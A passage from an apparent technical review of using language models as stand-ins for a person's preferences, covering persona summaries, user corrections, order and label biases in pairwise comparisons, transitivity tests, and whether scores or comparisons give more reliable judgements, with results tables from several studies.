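| Llama 3.3 70B, Chatbot Arena | 56.7 | 53.7 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM | 54.4 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 53.7 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 57.9 |
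| Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM | 52.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |

The 70B model scored slightly worse with the persona alone than with no information about the person, and adding the persona to the past choices did not improve its score. The margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.25 on PRISM, so the persona may not have lowered the scores, but there is no sign that it helped. The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

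The 8B model benefited more, at least on Chatbot Arena. When Ryan and colleagues gave it better instructions for writing personas, which they had developed with the 70B model, its score with both kinds of information rose to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. So the wording of a summary prompt can matter a lot, and nobody has published a test of LILO's prompt.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, went further and trained the summariser. Their system, PLUS, pairs it with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a user will choose. The summariser learns to write whatever makes those predictions more accurate, while the reward model learns to use the summaries. Here is how often small reward models were right with different information about the user:

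| Users | None | Past conversations in full | Summary, untrained summariser | Summary, trained summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, wanting helpfulness or honesty | 58.1 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Simulated, with mixtures of four priorities | 53.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Simulated, with new favourite pets | 49.5 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 93.7 |
| Real (PRISM) | 59.8 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

LILO's model writes its summaries from a prompt, without this kind of training, so the untrained column is the relevant one. In the first two rows, its figures are about the same as those for the full conversations. Using GPT-4o as the summariser, with a larger reward model, gave 59.3% and 60.8%, so using a stronger model to write the summaries wasn't enough to match the trained summariser on the first test.

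The pets test shows that even an untrained summary can help when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on users who liked cats or dogs, then tested them on users who liked rabbits or birds. Models that read full conversations generalized less well to the new animals than those that read summaries, though the margins of error were 8 to 10 points. On the original cats and dogs, accuracy was 100% with full conversations and 96% with untrained summaries. Some of those summaries missed the relevant preference, including one that described a user who wanted "short, factual information" but didn't mention which animal the user preferred.

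Stronger models may benefit less from a summary. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI agents, GPT-5.2 turned users' histories into explicit lists of preferences, which replaced the histories in the prompt. Over 500 sessions, the share of correct first choices rose from 23.2% to 24.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 22.9% to 24.8% for Qwen3-235B, but went from 25.4% to 25.3% for GPT-5.2 itself. The gains amount to only six to ten sessions, and the two models that improved used a stronger model's interpretation of the histories, whereas in LILO the same model writes and uses the summary.

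Nam and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave their trained summaries to larger models. On controversial topics in PRISM, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52% to 73%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 69% to 72%. They didn't give either model the full conversations for comparison. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, because the smallest model Ryan and colleagues tested (3 billion parameters) got no benefit from their standard personas.

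A predictor that does equally well with a summary and a full history may also be making little use of either. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, fine-tuned models to predict Amazon ratings of films and TV shows. The average error was 0.78 with written profiles and 0.76 with the original reviews. But when the profile-based model ranked a title the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed, it placed the liked title around the middle, close to chance, which shows that it had learned little about which titles suited which user.

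The summaries in all these studies come mainly from what people did, such as choosing an answer, editing a text or reviewing a film, so the summariser has to infer their reasons. LILO's decision maker explains their goals in words, which should make the summary easier to get right but also less necessary. The evidence therefore gives some reason to keep the original messages in the prompt, as LILO does, but it doesn't establish whether adding a summary to them helps.

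### Letting the person correct the summary

An obvious remedy is to show the decision maker the summary. The traveller could delete the $300 limit in a few seconds, but she would never see the hundreds of judgements it affected. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but don't test this.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a more structured version in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. In the groups that gave corrections, the software showed three statements after each choice about what the choice seemed to reveal, such as a liking for highly emotional films. Some people could keep or delete each statement, and others could change its strength on a five-step scale. A statistical model then predicted each person's other choices, with and without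 the corrections.

| Type of correction | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The small drop for films is within the margin of error. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is also when a system like LILO has the least information. They worked best when weighted fairly low relative to the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues found this weight after the live experiment by testing on held-out participants. The heavier weight used in the live experiment gave weaker results.

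In all four groups, people preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even in the group where the corrections didn't improve the predictions. A decision maker's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it will produce the right choices. This may be partly because vague summaries are easy to agree with. When Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare personas with what users had said they wanted from a chatbot, it found a strong match for 56% of the 70B model's personas and for 46 to 47% of personas paired with a random user.

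A correction to the summary also has to change the model's judgements. Mamie and van den Bergh changed a profile's stated preference from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers. The predicted ratings rose slightly, by about the same amount for romance, action and crime, and the share of crime titles in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%. They attribute this to training the model to predict star ratings rather than to rank titles for a user. A general-purpose model that reads the summary in its prompt may respond much better, but a developer would need to check.

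The traveller could check the summary by seeing how each line affects the ranking. She may have no opinion on whether an hour of her time is worth $20 or $30, but she can choose between flight A and flight B, and her choice rules out one of the two values. None of these experiments had people correct a free-text summary like LILO's and then measured whether the model's judgements moved closer to their own.

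## How reliable the model's comparisons are

The most direct way to check a stand-in's comparisons is to test it on a decision maker whose true utilities the researchers know, so that every pair has a right answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues did this with LILO's simulated decision makers. They compared the model's labels with the true utilities on three problems that use the synthetic process, with 16 random seeds. On average, about 85% of the labels were right in the first round, and more than 90% were right later, when the model had more feedback. At these rates, about four of 28 labels would be wrong in a first round, and about six of 64 in a later one.

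The conditions were easier than most real ones, because the opening message in each of the three problems gave a target for every measurement. Kobalczyk and colleagues report no accuracy for the office worker, whose opening message was much vaguer. By comparison, the model in Soumalias and colleagues' course-allocation experiment was correct about 72% of the time.

### Errors on close pairs

A model that averages 90% accuracy can still have a high error rate on the hardest pairs. Suppose three quarters of the pairs are far apart in utility and the model gets 97% of them right, while the other quarter are close and it gets 70% right. Its average is then about 90%. Kobalczyk and colleagues publish only averages, so their results don't show how the errors are spread.

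The rise from 85% to over 90% is also hard to interpret. The first eight outcomes come from random settings. Later rounds add good outcomes to the table, and it is easy to compare a good outcome with a poor one from round one. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the model learned nothing more about the decision maker.

A mistake on a close pair usually does little harm. If the traveller's utilities for two flights are 90 and 88, she loses 2 when the software picks the wrong one, whereas she would lose 80 if it picked C over B. But a successful search ends with several good outcomes with similar utilities, and finding the best of them depends on the comparisons the model is most likely to get wrong.

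### The order of the options

Close pairs are also where irrelevant features of the prompt have the most influence. The best-studied feature is the order in which the options appear. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, represent it with log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. In slightly simplified notation, the log-odds of choosing flight X over flight Y are

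t + b when X comes first, and t − b when X comes second,

where t is the model's tendency towards X itself and b is the pull of first place. Here is the effect of the same pull, b = 0.5, on a close pair and on a pair that is far apart:

| Tendency towards X | Chance of X when listed first | Chance of X when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (t = 0.2) | 67% | 43% |
| Strong (t = 3) | 97% | 92% |

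Swapping the order reverses the usual answer for the close pair and hardly affects the answer for the other pair. Experiments show the same pattern. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that order matters most when the options are close in quality. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that order changes a model's answer more often when the model is less certain, and that it mostly affects which of the few highest-ranked options the model picks.

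Options usually have labels as well as positions, such as the "option_0" and "option_1" in LILO's prompts, and a model may favour a label wherever it appears. Separating the two effects takes four versions of the question. Suppose flight B's chance of beating flight A is as follows:

| | B labelled option_0 | B labelled option_1 |
|---|---|---|
| B listed first | 80% | 70% |
| B listed second | 76% | 66% |

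The row averages are 75% and 71%, so listing a flight first adds 4 percentage points. The column averages are 78% and 68%, so labeling it option_0 adds 10. An ordinary swap always labels the first flight option_0, so it would show a drop from 80% to 66% but not that most of the drop comes from the label.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, used this design on three commercial models that return choices and probabilities directly instead of writing text. The models compared 1,500 pairs in each of three tasks. The numbers are changes in the probability of choosing a text, in percentage points:

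| Task and change | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier text: listed first instead of second | −2.3 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| Funnier text: labelled B instead of A | +3.9 | −8.6 | −1.5 |
| More helpful answer: listed first | −2.3 | −0.1 | −4.4 |
| More helpful answer: labelled B | −1.6 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Better summary: listed first | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Better summary: labelled B | −0.5 | +8.2 | −1.4 |

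Clef Flash would pass a test for position effects alone, but its label effect is larger than any position effect in the table and runs in opposite directions for jokes and summaries. When Agrawal and Mamidi resent identical requests, the models changed their choice at most 3.2% of the time on average, so a developer who only repeated the same prompt would have found them very steady.

The effects are larger in general chat models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had four models choose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. For Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B, swapping the order of the two qualities reversed the choice in nearly half of the pairs with a clear answer. Yazan reports this problem for only those two models. Many of the pairs may be close because the questions have no right answer, and all four models answered without reasoning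 first.

Whether a model favours the first or the last option can depend on the format of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely, but the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice. A developer therefore can't use a correction measured in one format for every other format.

Longer lists add to the problem, which matters for LISTEN's tournament, where the model picks one item from a batch of 32. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) had a model judge whether a document was relevant to a query when it appeared among others. Order accounted for about 16% of the variation in the answers with two documents in the prompt and 36% with ten. The choice of other documents accounted for about 9% in both cases,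 and the rest was sampling variation. They call this split a rough guide because the sources of variation aren't independent.

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) studied models that rank recommendations. Giving every position an equal share of top places on average did not necessarily stabilize the comparisons between particular items.

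### Wording and irrelevant information

The traveller's software could ask the model which flight she would prefer or which she would rather avoid. With two options, the answers should be opposites. When Agrawal and Mamidi asked Clef Flash for the worse of two summaries and took the other as its choice, agreement with human judges fell from 74% to about 51%, close to guessing. The survey on reward modelling describes a similar problem in maths questions that have a correct answer, where a word such as "more" or "less" in the question biases the model towards giving that word as its answer.

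Popularity labels had an even larger effect on some choices. Agrawal and Mamidi told the models that 80% of previous readers preferred one text and 20% the other, but instructed them to judge only the texts. Reversing these made-up figures changed Perplexity Decider's choice of the funnier text in 40% of pairs. Flight listings often include ratings and "most popular" badges. A stand-in for a traveller who doesn't care about popularity should be able to ignore such a badge, even though it may be useful evidence about travellers in general.

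### Asking in both orders

The standard control for order effects is to ask each question twice, with the options swapped, and combine the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, averaging the two log-odds cancels the effect of being listed first, b, and leaves t. Half the difference between the log-odds gives b. Asking in only one order gives t + b, and no number of repeats in that order can separate the two.

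When the software receives only the chosen option, it can count conflicting answers from the two orders as a tie, as Yazan did. This stops position from creating a false winner, but discards any weak tendency the model had towards one option. The software can instead randomise the order and ask about each pair once. The position effect then becomes random error spread over many pairs, which is closer to what LILO's Gaussian process assumes.

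LILO's published procedure gets one label per pair and doesn't specify which outcome is listed first. If earlier outcomes were always listed first, a bias towards the first option would make the proxy model underrate new outcomes in every round. Asking about each pair in both orders would remove most of this risk, but 64 labels would then cover only 32 pairs.

Swapping the order can't show whether the person has a preference. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices are compatible with any share of ties. If a model picks flight X in 60% of forced answers, there may be no ties, or X and Y may be equally good in 90% of cases, with the remaining 10% split six to four. Only offering a third answer, such as "no preference", can distinguish these cases.

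### Cycles that noise can produce

Even when the order of the options is controlled, a model may pick A over B, B over C and C over A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tests for such cycles. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

A few cycles are compatible with a single utility function and noisy answers. In the logistic example from the first section, flight B beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 95% of the time, and B beats C 98% of the time. If the model answers each question once, its answers form a cycle in about 2.5% of attempts. With three equally good flights, this rises to 25%, because two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles. Researchers need the probability of each answer to tell whether noise alone could explain the cycles they observe.

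One condition on those probabilities is strong stochastic transitivity. If X beats Y at least half the time, and Y beats Z at least half the time, then the rate at which X beats Z must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The flights satisfy this condition, since 98% is higher than both 73% and 95%. Any model with one utility per option and the same kind of independent noise on every utility also satisfies it, because the utility gap between X and Z is at least as large as the gap between X and Y or between Y and Z, and a larger gap gives a higher chance of winning.

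### Testing whether one noisy ranking is enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this condition in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair among 50 items, picking the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the US city with the larger population, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels, and ran each version repeatedly.

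Chawla and colleagues rank the items by their average win rate against all the others. Then they take every group of three items in that order and measure how far the group falls short of the condition. If X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time and X beats Z only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points (70 minus 55). They average the shortfalls over all the groups.

Some shortfall will appear by chance even if the model has one ranking, so the last step is to estimate how much. Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into the probability that the model picks one over the other. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and equals 50% at zero. They use it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and check how often the simulated shortfall is as large as the real one.

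For nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was too large to come from a single ranking with this kind of noise. The excess remained statistically significant when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each fixed wording and order, so it was not caused by pooling answers from different wordings and orders.

The size of the excess varied widely. It was typically 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which would hardly affect any decision. The curve is also only an approximation, because differences in average win rate don't correspond exactly to differences in utility. The smallest excesses therefore deserve little weight.

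Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers under any noise of this kind. One ranking could still explain them if the noise varies from pair to pair. Suppose flight A2 is identical to flight A except that it costs $5 more. A model will pick A over A2 practically every time, even though the difference in utility is tiny. Against a very different flight D, A might win 66% of the time and A2 65%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat D nearly 100% of the time, since A beats A2 that often. The 66% in this example is more than 30 points too low, even though one utility function can rank all three flights. Near-duplicates like these may also have affected the moral dilemmas, where two items could be the same type of person crossing with a different traffic signal.

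### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that the answers come from several rankings, each free of cycles. The traveller's two sentences show how this could happen. They contain no prices, so suppose that each time it answers, the model draws one of three readings at random with equal probability:

| Reading of the description | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
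| $20 an hour, $150 for a night landing | $400 | $410 | $510 | A, B, C |
| $30 an hour, $60 for a night landing | $490 | $460 | $470 | B, C, A |
| $20 an hour, $20 for a night landing | $400 | $410 | $380 | C, A, B |

A ranks above B in the first and third readings, so A beats B in two thirds of the answers. B beats C by the same majority, from the first and second readings, and C beats A, from the second and third. The majorities form a cycle, although each answer came from a valid utility function. Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the 18th century. A Gaussian process fitted to equal numbers of these labels would give the three flights about the same utility.

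To look for such mixtures, Chawla and colleagues fit a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, this fitted model draws one ranking according to fixed weights, then either chooses at random or applies the Bradley–Terry formula to that ranking's scores. The table gives the effective number of rankings for each combination. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

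| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

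Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, with little or no gain on jokes and populations.

The mixture model needed only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations, even though the earlier test had found excess violations in all eight. One of them was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the typical excess was 7.7 points, among the larger ones in the study. Additional rankings in the mixture model therefore did not capture whatever caused the violations in these cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons. The mixture model also does not account for wording or presentation order, so some of its rankings may reflect different versions of the prompt.

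A second ranking can also reflect confusion about a fact rather than a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st in its main ranking of cities. In two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, it placed Denver third, nearly level with New York.

### The test on moral principles

A mixture of rankings can produce cycles only up to a limit. No single ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three statements. Under any mixture, the probabilities of the three statements therefore add up to at most 2. The flight example reaches this limit, because each of its three probabilities is two thirds. If a model gave each of the three answers 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

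Wasson and colleagues used conditions of this kind in their study of moral principles. They collected 60 sets of answers, one for each combination of five models, six groups of scenes and two presentation orders. Each set contained 21 comparisons among seven principles. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's scores for the first token, so they didn't need to allow for sampling variation.

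| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees, with at least 90% probability for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets in the second row. DeepSeek V3.2 met the first condition in nine of its 12 sets and the second in none, so its comparisons often followed a ranking, but only weakly.

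A model can meet the first condition without meeting the third. Suppose it always picks A over B and B over C, but splits evenly between A and C. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority choice for every pair that has one. But a mixture of rankings could match the first two results only if every ranking in it put A above B and B above C. Every ranking would then also put A above C, so the mixture would pick A over C every time instead of half the time.

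The low count for mixtures is a problem for Chawla and colleagues' explanation. Bradley–Terry choices, random choices and weighted combinations of the two all belong to the family that Wasson and colleagues tested. For the 47 sets that failed, no version of the mixture model could reproduce the probabilities exactly, however many rankings it used. The two studies are compatible, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong. They also used different models and questions, and Wasson and colleagues' models answered without reasoning. But better prediction alone is weak evidence that a model switches between coherent rankings.

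People seem to do better than models on tests of transitivity. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one on moral judgements, in which human choices were consistent with transitivity once the analysis allowed for noise or shifting preferences. These studies suggest that gross violations are rare in people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though, because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of answers and allow for chance. A small violation that counts against a model could therefore go unnoticed in a person. People's moral judgements also change with the order and wording of the question, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unclear whether this effect is larger in models.

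### From the model's own choices to a person's

The experiments on jokes, summaries, self-improvement and moral dilemmas measured the models' own choices, not predictions about a particular person, so we can't assume their error rates apply to a model standing in for someone. A detailed description of the person's preferences may reduce order effects and cycles by making one option clearly better. A vague description may increase them, because it adds uncertainty about the person to the model's existing instability.

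A cycle also means something different when the model is predicting. In the flight example, the three readings are three guesses about one traveller, whose own preferences may be transitive. A majority vote on each pair ignores the size of the differences. Averaging each flight's total cost over the three readings gives about $427 for B, $430 for A and $453 for C, which removes the cycle and happens to match her real order. But the software can only take that average if the model supplies reliable numbers as well as comparisons.

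## How reliable the model's scores are

A developer who wants numbers from a stand-in has to choose what kind of number to ask for. The traveller's software could ask for a rating ("How good is flight B for her, out of ten?"), a probability ("How likely is she to be satisfied with flight B?") or a price ("What is the most she would pay for flight B?").

A price is in dollars, so the fare can be subtracted from it. If the model's estimate of the most she would pay is $400 and the fare is $310, the utility is 90, as in the first section's table. A rating has no unit, so the step from 7 to 8 may mean more or less to her than the step from 8 to 9. A developer can check the probability that she will be satisfied by counting how often she is, but it doesn't measure how satisfied she would be.

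### Why a probability of satisfaction isn't a utility

Suppose the traveller is satisfied with any flight whose utility is at least 50, and the model's uncertainty about each utility follows a bell curve:

| Flight | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Probability that she is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 98% |
| B | 90 | 20 | 98% |
| B, with more uncertainty | 90 | 30 | 91% |

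In the first two rows the probabilities are equal, although B is better by 20. In the third row the probability favours A, although B is still better on average.

Converting utilities to probabilities distorts the gaps between flights, even when every utility is equally uncertain. With a standard deviation of 10, utilities of 40 and 60 become 16% and 84%, while utilities of 70 and 90 become 98% and almost 100%. The same 20-point gap in utility becomes 68 percentage points for the first pair and about 2 for the second. Good flights therefore get similar probabilities, although telling them apart matters most in a search.

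In one scoring variant of LILO, the model estimates the probability that the decision maker will be satisfied with each outcome, and this probability is used as the outcome's utility. But Kobalczyk and colleagues gave their simulated decision makers a utility scale on which 1 means very satisfied, 0.5 neutral and 0 very dissatisfied. A person with a utility of 0.7 for an office climate is fairly satisfied with it, so a model that predicted this person perfectly could correctly give a 0.95 probability that they are satisfied. In practice the model may treat the question as a request for a rating, which would make the mismatch less harmful.

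### LILO with scores instead of comparisons

Kobalczyk and colleagues ran LILO both ways. The first version of their paper used three problems based on the synthetic process, with 30 runs each, and the final version used all ten problems, with 16 runs each.

After every round, they measured the true utility of the best outcome found so far and of the tested outcome that the Gaussian process ranked first. The second measure matters because few people would want to look through 64 office climates for their favourite, so the software has to recommend one. The software can find an excellent climate in round four and still recommend a worse one in round eight.

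LILO did better with comparisons than with scores on both measures. The results are plotted as curves, with no table of values, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, citing studies in which comparisons of medical images were more consistent than ratings.

For a developer choosing between these two versions of LILO, this is the right experiment. It is weaker evidence that a model's comparisons are more accurate than its scores, because several other things changed too:

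| | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which outcome does the person prefer? | How likely is the person to be satisfied? |
| Answer | 0 or 1 | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Outcomes judged per call | 2 | All of them, up to 64 |
| Different prompts per round | Up to 64 | 1 |
| Proxy model | Gaussian process for comparisons | Standard Gaussian process |

The comparison version uses much more computation because it makes a separate call for each pair, while the scoring version produces the whole list in one reply. In the first version of the paper, the software repeated every call five times, so a full round took 320 calls with comparisons and five with scores. A long reply may also make the later scores depend on the earlier ones.

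The two proxy models also handle the answers differently. A standard Gaussian process treats each score as the true utility plus random error. If the language model gives four good climates scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, the fitted curve will be nearly flat across them. The version for comparisons receives only a label for which climate was preferred in each pair, so it can estimate very different utilities for two good climates if the labels consistently favour one of them. Converting the scores into pairwise labels and fitting the same proxy model to both sets of labels would remove this difference.

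The two searches also diverge because the proxy model picks the next settings. A few different labels in round one lead to different outcomes in round two, and then to different questions for the decision maker. By round eight, the two versions are evaluating different climates after different conversations, so some of the final gap comes from what each search had already found.

### The same pairs judged both ways

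In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping the options fixed. GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and also compared 7,000 pairs of them directly, with ties allowed. Landesberg checked both the scores and the comparisons against stored reference scores.

| | From scores | From comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
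| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In the last row, picking at random would score 0% and always picking the better answer would score 100%. Some of the pairs were easy, because 500 of them included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

Most of the difference comes from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. It gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores differed, but when it compared the answers in those pairs, it was right 78.5% of the time. So it could often tell the two answers apart, but its scores were too coarse to show this.

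Scores may still be the better choice because they take less computation. Judging four answers takes four scores, but comparing every pair takes six comparisons. When Landesberg accounted for the tokens used in choosing the best of four, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5.

The choice of model may matter as much as the format. On a sample of 500 prompts, again choosing the best of four answers, GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement using scores alone, compared with 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, the lowest of the five models tested. LILO's main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, so comparisons may have a smaller advantage with a better scorer.

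Landesberg also found that the usual way of checking scores can overstate how well a model chooses between answers. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every chatbot, and a judge that recognises those prompts will look accurate without being much help in choosing an answer. Similarly, a stand-in might correctly give low scores to every flight on a bad route and high scores to every flight on a good one, but a traveller has to choose between flights in a single list. Developers should therefore measure accuracy within each list.

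### Bunched scores and shifting answers

Coarse scores like GPT-5's are a common problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, drawing ten ratings per response from each model. Each prompt had a preferred and a rejected response, and they ran the test on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

The ratings clustered near the top of the scale. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good to the model when it has nothing to compare them with.

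They report how often the preferred response got a strictly higher rating, and how often it got at least an equal one. The difference between these figures is the share of ties. Here are four of the models, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard:

| Model | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
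| | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1–5 | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| | 1–10 | 42.6% | 22.9% | 34.5% |

A finer scale reduces ties for all four models, but that is only useful if the new verdicts are mostly right. For Llama 3 70B, the share of right verdicts rises by 11 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 4. For Llama 3 8B both rise by about 10 points, and for InternLM2.5 both rise by nearly 18, as we would expect if these models had broken their ties at random. Fewer ties after a switch to a ten-point scale therefore don't show that the scores have become more informative.

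The ratings also shifted between identical calls. For the most stable models, 70 to 80% of ratings matched the model's most common rating for that response, compared with only 40 to 50% for the least stable. A one-point shift is more likely to change the ranking when scores are close together. Suppose flights A and B have average scores of 8.2 and 8.5, and individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the errors follow a bell curve and each flight is scored once, A will get the higher score about 38% of the time. Averaging repeated scores reduces this random variation, but it doesn't correct errors that recur in every call.

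When the software can read the model's token probabilities, it can get a finer score from a single call. If the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, the weighted score is 8.4. Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with ordinary ten-point ratings on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties at random. Average accuracy rose from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. But it fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, and when that model ranked 22 responses to a prompt, its weighted scores correlated slightly negatively with the reference ranking. Because the probabilities improve scores for some models and worsen them for others, a developer has to test the method on the model in question.

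The scoring instructions also affect reliability. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how reliably judge models rank AI systems over many questions. A reliable ranking took 18 judge models with a generic rubric, but three on the same prompts with a different template that had a ten-point scale and reference answers. A preference question has no reference answer, but a developer could at least describe what a 5 and a 9 would mean for this traveller.

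Anand found that a single judge model was enough to rank systems when it compared their answers instead of scoring them. When judges gave scores, they partly disagreed about which systems were better, and adding more questions can't remove this disagreement. Comparisons nearly eliminated it, but they also showed the order effect described in the previous section. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. These results are for rankings over many questions, where errors on individual questions partly cancel, so they don't show that one comparison of two flights is reliable.

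### When irrelevant features sway the judgement

The main evidence in favour of scores comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether features that shouldn't matter influence comparisons more than scores.

Their first experiment used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. A model judged pairs of answers. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone, including any mistakes. The judge evaluated the pair again, and the researchers counted how often the rewritten answer now won. Four open-weight models acted as judges, either comparing the answers or scoring each one separately from 1 to 7. These are the average flip rates over the three kinds of rewriting:

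| Judge | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. With comparisons, the larger Qwen model flipped less often than the smaller one, but the larger Llama model flipped more often. Order effects don't explain the gap between comparisons and scores, because Tripathi and colleagues combined the judge's answers from both orders.

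Scores are coarse, which may explain part of the gap. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip, but its scores couldn't separate good answers from bad ones. MT-Bench answers also have no objectively correct ranking, so some people might prefer the more assertive version. The flip rates alone therefore don't show that the scores were more accurate.

A second experiment addresses both problems. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as a required number of paragraphs, and used a program to check whether the answers followed them. They told the judges to consider only the formatting. When one answer followed all the rules and the other broke some, both comparisons and scores usually identified the better one. Then the researchers made the worse answer more assertive. If it broke only one or two rules, the comparisons became much less accurate,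 while the scores' accuracy hardly changed.

On the same prompts, when both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, they received equal scores in 85 to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, even though they had that option.

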